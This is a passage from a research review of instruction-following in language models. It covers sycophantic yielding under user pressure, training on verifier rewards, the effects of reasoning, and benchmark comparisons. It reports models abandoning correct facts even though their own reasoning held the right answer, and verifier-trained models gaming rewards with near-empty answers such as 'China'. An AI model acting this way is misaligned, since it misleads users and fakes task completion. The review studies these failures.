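The evidence therefore supports "fully independent" only in the sense that formatting and yielding are separable. A model that formats well may or may not give way under pressure, so a tester has to measure both. Showing that a formatting score carries no information about yielding would take a much larger sample.

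### Opinions and facts

Changing a correct answer to a factual question is usually a mistake, but changing an opinion about remote work isn't necessarily one, since the user may have a point. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three of the same models, or close versions of them, on multiple-choice exam questions where the user pushed back without giving any argument.

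| Model | Flips on opinions (Jeong) | Flips on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 38.6% |

The order reverses completely. The two tests also differ in the number of turns and the kind of pressure, so the subject may not be the only cause. But Gemma 2's 100% on opinions doesn't mean it agrees with whatever a user says.

Uncertainty doesn't fully explain why models give way on facts either. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026), Qwen2.5 32B gave way on 52.3% of all medical diagnosis questions and on 48.9% of those where the researchers measured no uncertainty in its answers.

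### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested larger models over longer conversations. Each of 200 conversations begins with a question that assumes something false. Half involve factual errors, such as the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and half involve stereotypes about a group. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user who is sure of the false belief, replies to each answer with a new argument, and never concedes.

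A judge scores each reply from 4 (firmly correct) to 0 (collapse), and the conversation ends at a collapse or after 25 turns. A reply counts as a collapse only if the model asserts the false belief as generally true. The published collapse rates include questions that the model got wrong at the start, so this table leaves those out:

| Model | Facts, by turn 5 | Facts, by turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 25 |
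|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 23% | 64% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 73% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 91% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 97% | 62% |

All four models gave up facts more readily than they endorsed stereotypes. Tang and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises stereotypes but that no equivalent training teaches a model to defend a fact. The models rank in nearly the same order in each column. Claude's position is the least certain, because Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge.

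Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate yielding, and the jump between turns 5 and 25 supports that. But the jump doesn't show that models weaken as the conversation goes on, since 25 turns also give them more chances to fail. Of the 75 factual questions on which GPT-5.6 Terra had not collapsed by turn 5, it collapsed on 27% in the next five turns. For the remaining questions, the rates in the next three five-turn stretches were 15%, 11% and 17%. The model may have collapsed first on the questions where it was easiest to sway, which would hide any weakening.

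In 50% to 89% of the cases Tang and colleagues could examine where a model gave way, its written reasoning still contained the right answer. The share depended on the model and the type of question. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Tang and colleagues interpret such cases as a model choosing to please the user. The reasoning makes ignorance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't establish a motive.

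### Why rankings by family change

The wording of an objection can matter as much as the choice of model. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had models judge 240 short moral scenarios and then answer again after one more line from the user. They compared each result with an identical conversation that lacked the line. Some lines stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the answer without offering one. The figures are increases in the chance of a changed verdict, in percentage points:

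| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure had an average correlation of −0.01. The Claude models showed no common pattern, and Claude Opus 5 barely changed its verdicts under either kind. The effects of pressure were about 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's verdicts varied than on those where it always gave the same verdict, so a test with more borderline cases would make most models look less resistant to pressure.

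Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, used more ordinary conversations, with five messages from a simulated user who might want praise for poor work or support in a quarrel. A judge failed a model if it gave in, flattered the user or overstated the evidence. Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, failing 64.4% of 390 scenarios, and GLM 5.3 failed 55.1%. Grok 4.6 failed 26.2% and GPT-6 Astra 27.4%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 42.3%, but it was at a disadvantage because Pulipaka and colleagues had favoured scenarios it failed when they built the test.

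Gemini came last in both multi-turn studies and a GPT model came first or nearly first, although the studies used different model versions. A system prompt can change this order. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to prioritise accuracy, Gemini's failure rate fell to 7.4%, well below Kimi K3's 22.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell to 3.1%.

The same prompt made Gemini colder. Its failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% in 110 separate scenarios that tested whether a model acknowledged the user's feelings and choices. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and warmth, cut Gemini's yielding rate to 24.9% without making it colder than before. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

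## What training changes

Unlike a system prompt, which affects a model's behavior in one conversation, training changes the model itself. To find out what a stage of training does, researchers need two models that differ only in that stage, and such pairs exist mostly among small open models.

### Instruction tuning and preference training

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It estimated each model's mastery of 100 skills, on a scale from 0 to 1, from answers to five benchmarks, including IFEval. After tuning, average mastery rose by more than 0.01 on 38 skills and fell by more than 0.01 on 36.

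With 100 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about five differences would look significant by chance, so Arda and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05%. Fourteen skills changed significantly by that standard. Eleven rose, mostly instruction-following skills, and three fell by 0.06 or less. On the skills that come mainly from IFEval, the average gain was 0.126, and every model family they examined improved. Every family also got slightly worse on skills from MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning.

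Arda and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Developers often add preference training before they release a tuned model, so the differences within the 81 pairs can reflect both kinds of training. Some of the gain on IFEval may also come from learning to answer a prompt rather than continue it.

The effects of each training stage are easier to distinguish in Tülu 3 8B, because Pyatkin and colleagues tested the same model after each one. The last row shows the results of their own additional training, which started from the model in the second row. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge to compare answers to open-ended requests, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

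| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After instruction tuning | 72.8% | 20.7% | 12.4 | 76.2% |
| After preference training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5 | 84.3% |
| Released model, after reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 28.9% | 34.5 | 87.6% |
| Preference-trained model, then trained on verifiers | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3 | 83.2% |

Preference training improved the IFEval score by 8.3 points, but its largest effect was on AlpacaEval 2, where the score nearly tripled. Training on verifiers led to large gains on constraints but a large loss on AlpacaEval 2.

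Training might also separate facets of a disposition that don't differ in a base model. Jeong reports that preference training creates such differences, for example between formatting and yielding. The study includes only one untuned model, so this is still a hypothesis.

### Training on the verifiers

To build their training data, Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data and attached up to six constraints to each. They used a list of known conflicts to avoid combining constraints that contradict each other. The constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and from IFTrain, a set of 29 new types that don't appear in IFBench. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

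For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers and the verifiers scored them. If $v_i(y)$ is 1 when answer *y* meets constraint *i* and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the weight of that constraint, the reward is

$$R(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,v_i(y)$$

With equal weights of 1, an answer that meets three of five constraints earns 3, whether or not it is useful. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes answers that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and the others less likely.

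The gains extended to models other than Tülu and to constraint types not used in training. On IFEval, whose constraint types were used in training, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rose from 74.7% to 89.1% and OLMo 2 rose from 61.7% to 74.5%. On IFBench, which tests types left out of training, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 31.3% to 45.9% and OLMo 2 from 16.7% to 44.6%.

Models trained directly from a base model scored higher still on IFBench, between 46.6% and 54.1%. However, they also reasoned before answering and could write up to 10,240 tokens rather than 2,048, so starting from a base model may not explain the higher scores.

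More varied training helped. Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with fewer, even though IFEval combines at most three and IFBench at most two. Leaving length or keyword constraints out of the training data lowered IFEval scores the most. Leaving out format constraints made little difference, probably because Tülu already met 94% of them.

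Pyatkin and colleagues also used the verifiers for preference training, pairing an answer that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. They compared this with reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and starting from the same preference-trained Tülu. Reinforcement learning scored 89.7% on IFEval and preference training scored 79.7%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts. In this comparison, the advantage of reinforcement learning was therefore mostly on familiar constraints.

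Training on one conversational format doesn't necessarily help with another. Pyatkin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary IFBench prompts and on a version in which a follow-up message asks the model to rewrite an answer so that it meets the constraint:

| Training data | Single message | Follow-up message |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages | 45.9% | 71.7% |
| Follow-up messages | 34.7% | 68.6% |
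| Both | 54.8% | 72.9% |

The follow-up test puts the constraint in the latest message, so it doesn't measure persistence. Yang trained Qwen3 models with a method designed for instructions that change during a conversation. For the 32-billion-parameter model, six multi-turn scores rose by an average of 14.7 points and three single-turn scores by 8.6. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gains were nearly equal, at 6.5 and 6.1. Some scores had more room to rise than others, so these results are only modest evidence that training can improve persistence separately from single-turn instruction-following.

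The drop on AlpacaEval 2 suggests that training with verifiers made Tülu's answers worse, and a separate judge also preferred the answers Tülu wrote before this training. To limit the decline, Pyatkin and colleagues added a model that predicts people's preferences. If an answer had earned some reward from the verifiers, they added 1 to that reward when the predicted preference was above a threshold and subtracted 0.5 when it wasn't.

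With this change, AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6 and IFEval stayed at 86.1%, but IFBench fell to 30.0%. Less than a quarter of the IFBench gain remained, though the paper describes instruction-following as slightly lower. The two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of answers sampled for each prompt, so the preference score may not account for the whole drop in IFBench.

### Passing the check without doing the task

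Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain how verifier rewards can damage answers. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the answer. Then

$$p(y\mid x,c)\propto p(c\mid y,x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The first factor on the right is high when the answer meets the constraints. The second is high when the answer would be a likely response to the request alone. A verifier measures only the first, so a model can increase its reward by writing an answer that meets the constraints but barely addresses the request.

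This happened in all five of their experiments, which used Tülu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning. One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four but left out the markers. Afterwards it wrote:

> !?!? preludes !?!? caprichos !?!? romances !?!? ballads

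This passes the verifier, but the judge gave it 1 out of 10 as an answer to the request. These are the averages across the five experiments, including a modified reward called CaLIF:

| Training | IFBench prompts passed | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Verifier reward | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CaLIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Shorter answers are probably part of the reason. The average answer from Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning fell from 485 tokens to 152, and a shorter text has fewer places to break a rule that applies to every word. Quality fell most on these constraints.

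Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, because the judge rates how well the response answers the request, and a strange constraint can make any response worse. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts the models had already passed before training.

The same pattern appears in released models. Yoon and colleagues compared three preference-trained OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning. Afterward, all three met more constraints but answered the requests less well. Their training also included other tasks, so the verifiers may not be the only cause.

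CaLIF is meant to restore the missing factor. Before training, the model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and another without them. CaLIF measures how likely the model is to write each answer given the request alone, and uses the two likelihoods as lower and upper limits. During training, an answer whose likelihood falls between the limits gets a bonus if it meets any constraint. An answer below the lower limit keeps only the verifier reward, and one above the upper limit gets no reward.

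The upper limit prevents the model from writing long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded likelihood, Qwen3-1.7B wrote this kind of text, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CaLIF preserved quality but gained only 7.7 points on IFBench, compared with 18 for the ordinary reward. It did better on requirements that programs can't check. On three benchmarks that use judges, CaLIF improved 40 of 45 scores over the starting models, while the verifier reward improved 14. The ordinary reward's effect on AdvancedIF's complex requests varied between models. Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning fell from 18.1% to 12.4%, but Qwen3-4B with reasoning rose from 41.1% to 44.6%.

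### Rewarding content as well as form

Another way to protect the answer is to include its content in the reward. Goldstein and colleagues did this with LIFT-Train, a set of 34,258 tasks built and scored in the same way as LIFT-Bench. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on LIFT-Train and, separately, on data with IFTrain's program-checked constraints:

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
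|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

Each dataset mainly improved the benchmark that resembles it. LIFT-Train avoided the small losses on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, but its gains outside LIFT-Bench were at most 1.1 points, so it hardly improved instruction-following in general.

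The two runs differed much more in the answers they produced. With IFTrain, the median answer on held-out prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps, and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned at least 80% of the reward. For example, one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word repeated more than four times, and the model earned the full reward by answering only "China". With LIFT-Train, the median length stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words earned at least 80% of the reward.

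The lengths aren't directly comparable, because LIFT-Train asks for documents and IFTrain often asks for something shorter. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also trained on an IFEval-style version of LIFT-Train without outlines, and the answers didn't collapse there either. The topics still differed, so content checks are the most likely explanation but not the only possible one.

LIFT-Train's reward may have the same problem. Goldstein and colleagues say that a correctly formatted response with no meaningful content would score close to zero. But, as in LIFT-Bench, most of the reward covers both program-checked constraints and content, so such a response could still earn a substantial share.

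### Why studies of reasoning disagree

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning made models worse at following instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, introduced MathIF, which attaches one to three constraints, such as a word limit or a required final phrase, to 420 maths problems. They also trained four Qwen2.5 models on maths, either by imitating worked solutions from a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, or both. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

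| Training | All constraints met | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| The same, with a small bonus for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning training improves intelligence at the expense of obedience. The result is clear for this model, but the other three met all the constraints on at most 10% of the 420 problems before training, and none of them met all the constraints on more than nine fewer problems afterwards. The training also gave no reward for meeting constraints, so the loss may come from practising only maths rather than from learning to reason.

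They suggest that a long chain of reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, which supports this, though its maths score fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. They also found lower compliance after longer reasoning, but this is weaker evidence because hard problems may cause both. Forcing a small model to keep reasoning also made it comply less often, which is better evidence that length itself can reduce compliance.

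In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt instead of the training. When they told models to reason step by step, 13 of 14 met fewer IFEval constraints. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%. The researchers read the responses and found that reasoning helped with structure and unusual keywords. It hurt when a model planned the content but missed a simple limit, or added an explanation that broke a rule.

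The losses were much smaller for models with built-in reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 90.2% with reasoning on, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for V3, which doesn't reason first. Li and colleagues call these drops consistent, but Claude's 0.4-point drop is too small to mean much. They also acknowledge that the models in such pairs may differ in other training.

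Later tests that turned reasoning on and off within one model found large gains:

| Model | What changed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Prompt to reason | IFEval | 75.2% → 59.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Built-in reasoning turned on | AdvancedIF, complex requests | 30.9% → 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Built-in reasoning turned on | *ComplexIF*, program-checked | 16.0% → 28.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Built-in reasoning turned on | *ComplexIF*, program-checked | 22.3% → 37.6% |
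| GPT-OSS 120B | Low to high reasoning effort | *ComplexIF*, program-checked | 12.7% → 23.1% |

One difference between the models is that developers trained Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 to reason and then write a separate answer, whereas Llama 3 8B was only prompted to do so. Differences between tasks can't fully explain why reasoning helped some models and hurt others, because both results occurred on ComplexBench. Every model that Li and colleagues prompted to reason did worse on it, while both Qwen3 models that Yoon and colleagues tested did better with reasoning turned on.

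The reward used in training probably matters as well. When Fu and colleagues rewarded correct maths, compliance fell. Pyatkin and colleagues also taught base models to reason, but rewarded them for meeting constraints, and got their best IFBench scores from those models. This suggests reasoning training doesn't have to weaken instruction-following, although the two studies used different tests and nobody has varied only the reward.

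The type of task may explain some of the remaining difference. A model can plan for a rule about the position of a word and check that it has followed it, and the rules in *ComplexIF* are hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. On a maths problem, much of the reasoning goes into finding the solution. On IFEval, strong models already meet most constraints without reasoning, so they can improve only a little, and they can still lower their scores by adding unnecessary text.

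Generation settings can reverse the result. When *ComplexIF* ran Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning at temperature 0, the model repeated itself without ever answering on 72.9% of tasks. If it had passed the remaining tasks at its usual rate, it would have scored about 8%, half its score without reasoning. The 28.0% in the table comes from the developer's recommended settings. Li and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, so loops might have lowered some of their scores too, although they don't report any.

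The gains from reasoning also came with much longer responses. Qwen3.5's average grew from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100. Running the same models on MathIF and *ComplexIF*, with reasoning on and off and the recommended settings for each, would test these explanations directly.

### What commercial models can't show

Most commercial developers release a finished model without the versions from earlier training stages, and describe its training only in outline. Readers therefore can't tell which stage caused a difference between two such models. Grok's lead over Claude on IFBench, for example, could come from training on similar constraints, from different preference data or from longer reasoning.

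Yoon and colleagues found a trade-off between following constraints and answer quality among leading models. Training on verifiers produces the same pattern, which hints that some of these models may have been trained that way, but a model could acquire the tendency in other ways. A high score with good answers wouldn't rule out training on verifiers either, since methods like CaLIF can limit the damage to answer quality.

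Turning a commercial model's reasoning on and off doesn't show what reasoning training did, because the model has usually had that training in both modes. Even the effect of using reasoning can be hard for outsiders to measure. *ComplexIF* studied it only in open models, partly because some commercial services filter prompts and return nothing. Proprietary models produced 246 of the 249 empty responses on its program-checked tasks, and each empty response counted as a failure to follow instructions.

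## Whether the facets are one ability, and how families compare

Grok 4.20 scored over 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on IFBench, but Claude did better on a test of putting the developer's instructions above the user's. If instruction-following were a single ability and both tests measured it well, the same model should have led on both. But one reversal between two models is weak evidence against a single ability, because every test has quirks. Researchers look for patterns across many models to find out whether several scores reflect one ability.

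### Correlations and factors

Here are invented scores for five models on three tests:

| Model | Word limits | Required keywords | Keeping an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| E | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Scores on the word-limit and keyword tests have a correlation of 0.7, while scores on the test of keeping an opinion have a correlation of only 0.1 with each. The first two tests seem to measure something in common that the third mostly does not.

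Five models are far too few to be sure of this, as are the nine in Jeong's study. A high correlation also doesn't show what two tests share. Large, well-trained models tend to do better at almost everything, so even scores in spelling and chemistry can rise together.

Factor analysis extends this to many tests at once. It assumes that the scores come from a few underlying quantities, called factors, plus something peculiar to each test. The researcher takes four steps:

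1. Compute the correlation between every pair of tests.
2. Find a few factors that would reproduce those correlations. Each test gets a "loading" on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related.
3. Rotate the factors mathematically, so that each one has high loadings from a small group of tests.
4. Name each factor after the tests that load on it most.

With one factor, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.12 fit the invented scores:

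$$0.84\times0.84\approx0.7\qquad\qquad0.84\times0.12\approx0.1$$

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor explains, which is about 70% for the first two tests and 1% for the third. The calculation doesn't show what the factor is. It could reasonably be called "counting words" or "general ability".

### A factor named instruction-following

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) applied factor analysis to the results of 60 instruction-tuned models from 24 families on 44 tasks, including summaries, exam questions and maths. They found eight factors, named the fourth "truthful instruction generation", and concluded that instruction-following is a distinct skill.

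The tasks behind this factor make the name hard to accept. The two that the paper highlights are TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and SQuALITY, which tests whether it summarises a long document faithfully. Neither measures whether a response meets constraints, and the 44 tasks include no instruction-following benchmark such as IFEval. SQuALITY also belongs mainly to another factor, "precision and fidelity", where its loading is 0.78. Because the factors are uncorrelated, its loading on the fourth can be at most

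$$\sqrt{1-0.78^2}\approx0.63$$

Language models generated the names from descriptions of the highest-loading tasks, and Maimon and colleagues then refined them. They correctly treat the names as summaries that don't affect the analysis, but the claim about instruction-following does depend on the name.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also dominates the factor. It scored 5.2 standard deviations above the average, so it accounts for about 45% of the variance in the 60 models' scores ($5.2^2/60$). The paper reports that its outlier check flagged no model. But if the check included each model in the sample it was compared with, it could not have flagged any, because the largest possible squared distance is 58 and the threshold for 44 tasks is about 72.

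The stability checks are some evidence for the factor. Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models five times, and all eight factors reappeared with little change. There was an 83% chance that at least one of those runs left out Gemini, but a run that removed Gemini on purpose would be more convincing.

Even a well-measured factor wouldn't show that instruction-following is independent of other abilities, because this version of the method forces the factors to be uncorrelated. Other choices can give very different results. Arda and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, metabench, in which a single factor explained 79% of the variance across six benchmarks.

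### How SkillEval diagnoses skills

A cognitive diagnosis model starts from a list of skills and the questions that need them. Psychologists developed these models to work out what a student has mastered from a set of exam answers. Arda and colleagues did the same for 3,811 language models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks:

1. GPT-4o mini read each question and listed the skills needed to answer it, which produced 13,276 different labels.
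2. A program grouped labels with similar meanings into 100 skills.
3. A table recorded which skills each question needs.
4. A neural network estimated each model's mastery of each skill, by finding the values that best predicted its right and wrong answers.

The predicted chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

$$p_{ij}=\text{sigmoid}\big(f(\alpha_j(\theta_i-d_j)\odot q_j)\big)$$

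Here $\theta_i$ is the model's list of mastery scores and $d_j$ is the question's difficulty on each skill. The list $q_j$ contains a 1 for each skill the question needs and a 0 for the rest, so only the needed skills affect the prediction. The number $\alpha_j$ reflects how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. The network *f* can combine skills in complicated ways, but higher mastery never lowers the prediction.

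Two questions from the paper show what such a diagnosis looks like. The figures are the shares of models that answered correctly:

| Question | Both skills | First skill only | Second skill only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book trades (following events; tracking objects) | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| IFEval prompt (word limits; adapting dialogue in Urdu) | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

The book problem seems to need both skills. On the IFEval prompt, models that had mastered only word limits did as well as models that had mastered both skills, so passing may not require the Urdu skill. In a broader check, three people judged 780 pairings of a skill with a question, and at least two of them accepted 83.6% of the pairings.

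### What the skill profiles show

The profiles are stable across training runs. When Arda and colleagues trained the network five times from different starting points, each skill's scores had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs. A rival method without named skills reached at most 0.43, even after they rotated its results into the best alignment. But every run used the same table of skills and questions, so a fresh set of labels might give different profiles.

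The profiles also predict performance on new questions. Averaged over those questions, the predictions had a correlation of 0.966 with models' real IFEval scores. A general measure of strength could do much of this, so Arda and colleagues checked how well mastery of a skill predicted accuracy on that skill's questions once they held other scores constant:

| Scores held constant | Remaining correlation | With skill labels shuffled |
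|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not reported |

The profiles therefore contain some information beyond benchmark scores, but almost none beyond ordinary scores on the subtasks.

Thirteen of the 100 skills appear only in IFEval, which has more unique skills than any of the other four benchmarks. This count comes from the question labels, so it shows that IFEval's questions look different but doesn't show that models need a separate ability to answer them.

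An experiment on transfer is better evidence, because it uses models' answers. Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval without IFEval or MuSR, a reasoning test, then had it choose the model most likely to pass each prompt in the two tests. On IFEval, the models it chose passed 41.0% of the time, slightly less often than randomly chosen models (43.7%). On MuSR, its choices did about as well as always using the strongest model. Skills missing from the training data can't fully explain the failure on IFEval, since 77% of its prompts involved only skills that the network had trained on.

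The same experiment gives evidence of a shared ability. The model with the best scores on the training questions passed 73.1% of the IFEval prompts, far above the random rate. General strength seems to carry over to instruction-following, while a detailed profile of strengths in maths, science and reasoning does not.

This applies to only one facet, because IFEval tests format, length and wording. Neither study tested whether models keep instructions through a long conversation, rank conflicting instructions or follow a procedure. There is little direct evidence on how the facets relate to each other. It includes a near-zero correlation between formatting and yielding across nine small models, and a correlation of 0.55 between IFBench scores and resistance to contrary examples across 13 models.

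### Why the choice of models limits both studies

Maimon and colleagues tested mostly older open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. When they derived their eight factors from 48 earlier models and applied them to 12 newer ones, the error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. They interpret this as movement within the same set of skills, but the increase could equally mean that newer models differ in ways the factors don't capture.

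SkillEval's sample is much larger, but many of its 3,811 models are further-trained versions of the same few open models, so each adds little new evidence. Suppose a sample of 100 models consists of ten originals, each with nine near-copies. If two tests are unrelated, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.20 for their correlation. But the sample effectively has only ten independent models, so the real margin is about 0.63.

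Including related models in the sample can also create a correlation between skills. If one developer trains on maths and formatting data while another uses neither, all the first developer's models will tend to do better at both. Scores on the two skills will then correlate across the sample, even if improving one skill does nothing for the other.

The relationships between skills may also differ between families. Arda and colleagues looked for pairs in which most models that have mastered one skill have mastered the other, but not the reverse. For example, 52 of the 55 models that had mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls had also mastered divisibility rules, but 115 others had mastered divisibility rules without the combinatorics. They repeated the search separately for Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi. Any two families shared only 9% to 31% of the pairs found in either. Many pairs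 qualified only at some cut-offs for mastery, so noise probably explains some of the difference.

### What a fair comparison of families needs

A family's best model can be a poor guide to the others. This table gives the average and range for every family with at least two models on Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation or on LIFT-Bench, from Goldstein and colleagues:

| Family | Constraint Saturation Evaluation | LIFT-Bench |
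|---|---|---|
| GPT | 35.4% (18.8–64.2%), 3 models | 0.72 (0.59–0.84), 5 models |
| Claude | 32.8% (17.3–49.6%), 3 models | 0.72 (0.63–0.81), 5 models |
| Gemini | 31.8% (24.1–39.4%), 2 models | not tested |
| Llama | 13.0% (11.6–15.0%), 3 models | not tested |
| Qwen | 12.6%, 1 model | 0.72 (0.65–0.79), 2 models |
| GLM | not tested | 0.78 (0.73–0.82), 2 models |

GPT, Claude and Gemini average within four points of each other on the first test, while the scores of the three GPT models span 45 points. On LIFT-Bench, GPT and Claude have the same average. Which of these families a model belongs to is therefore of little use in predicting its score. Newer versions don't always score higher, as Claude Opus 5 scored 0.76 on LIFT-Bench and Opus 4.8 scored 0.81.

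The averages depend on which models the researchers chose. Each benchmark tested only one DeepSeek model and one Kimi model, both large, whereas GPT's average on LIFT-Bench includes two "nano" models. A fair comparison would include several sizes and versions from each family and compare models of similar size. It would also report the spread within each family beside the gap between families, as the table does.

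Reasoning settings need to match too. Turning on reasoning raised Grok 4.20's score on conflicts between developer and user by 21 points, a bigger change than most gaps between families. Two companies' "high" settings may involve very different amounts of reasoning, so testers should also report how many tokens each model used. They should score every model the same way, including using the same judge and the same method of extracting answers, and allow each model enough tokens to finish its response.

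### DeepSeek V4 Pro on two benchmarks

Constraint Saturation Evaluation and LIFT-Bench both measure how well a model follows many constraints at once. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 22.4% of prompts on Constraint Saturation Evaluation, compared with 64.2% for GPT-5.5, but scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on LIFT-Bench (0.87 versus 0.84).

One possible cause is the requirement to put answers inside tags, which DeepSeek did only 73% of the time. But suppose that every untagged response failed, and that all of them would have passed with tags. DeepSeek's score would then have been

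$$22.4\%+27\%=49.4\%$$

This is the most that the tags could explain, and it is still well below GPT-5.5.

Partial credit is another obvious difference. LIFT-Bench averages over constraints, while the 22.4% counts only prompts that a model satisfied in full. But Vasileva also published more lenient scores for the same responses:

| Scoring | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints met | 64.2% | 22.4% | 41.8 |
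| Share of constraints met | 79.8% | 22.4% | 57.4 |
| Credit for near misses | 87.2% | 47.1% | 40.1 |

Giving partial credit for each constraint met widens the gap. DeepSeek met an unusually low share of constraints, which suggests that many of its failed responses met almost none, as would happen if answers were missing or unfinished.

The limit on output length could cause such failures. In the main test, each added constraint cut DeepSeek's constraint-level pass rate to about 73% of its previous value. With a higher limit, the figure was 87.7%. Over seven added constraints, the difference is large:

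$$0.730^7\approx0.11\qquad\qquad0.877^7\approx0.40$$

DeepSeek would keep 40% of its starting rate instead of 11%. GPT-5.5 kept about 83% by the same calculation, so the limit explains much, but not all, of DeepSeek's decline.

The two models also generated text under different settings. Vasileva ran DeepSeek at temperature 0, a setting GPT-5.5 doesn't accept. Nobody has reported whether DeepSeek got stuck repeating itself, as Qwen3.5 9B did at that setting in *ComplexIF*. Goldstein and colleagues averaged eight responses per task but don't state the temperature or reasoning settings, so the effect on the comparison is unknown.

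Differences in scope explain DeepSeek's lead on LIFT-Bench, but not its poor score on Constraint Saturation Evaluation. On LIFT-Bench, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead when constraints applied to single sections (0.96 against 0.94), and DeepSeek was well ahead when they applied to the whole document (0.81 against 0.71). The overall score weights these two settings equally, although 604 of the 784 tasks are section-level. Weighting every task equally would put DeepSeek at about 0.91 and GPT-5.5 at 0.90, effectively a tie. The constraints in Constraint Saturation Evaluation apply to the whole response, the setting in which DeepSeek did better on LIFT-Bench, so scope makes the conflict between the two tests harder to explain.

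The kind of constraint may account for much of what remains. A lenient judge scores many of LIFT-Bench's constraints, while Constraint Saturation Evaluation includes puzzles about word counts and letter patterns. Even with only one constraint in the prompt, DeepSeek met it 80.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

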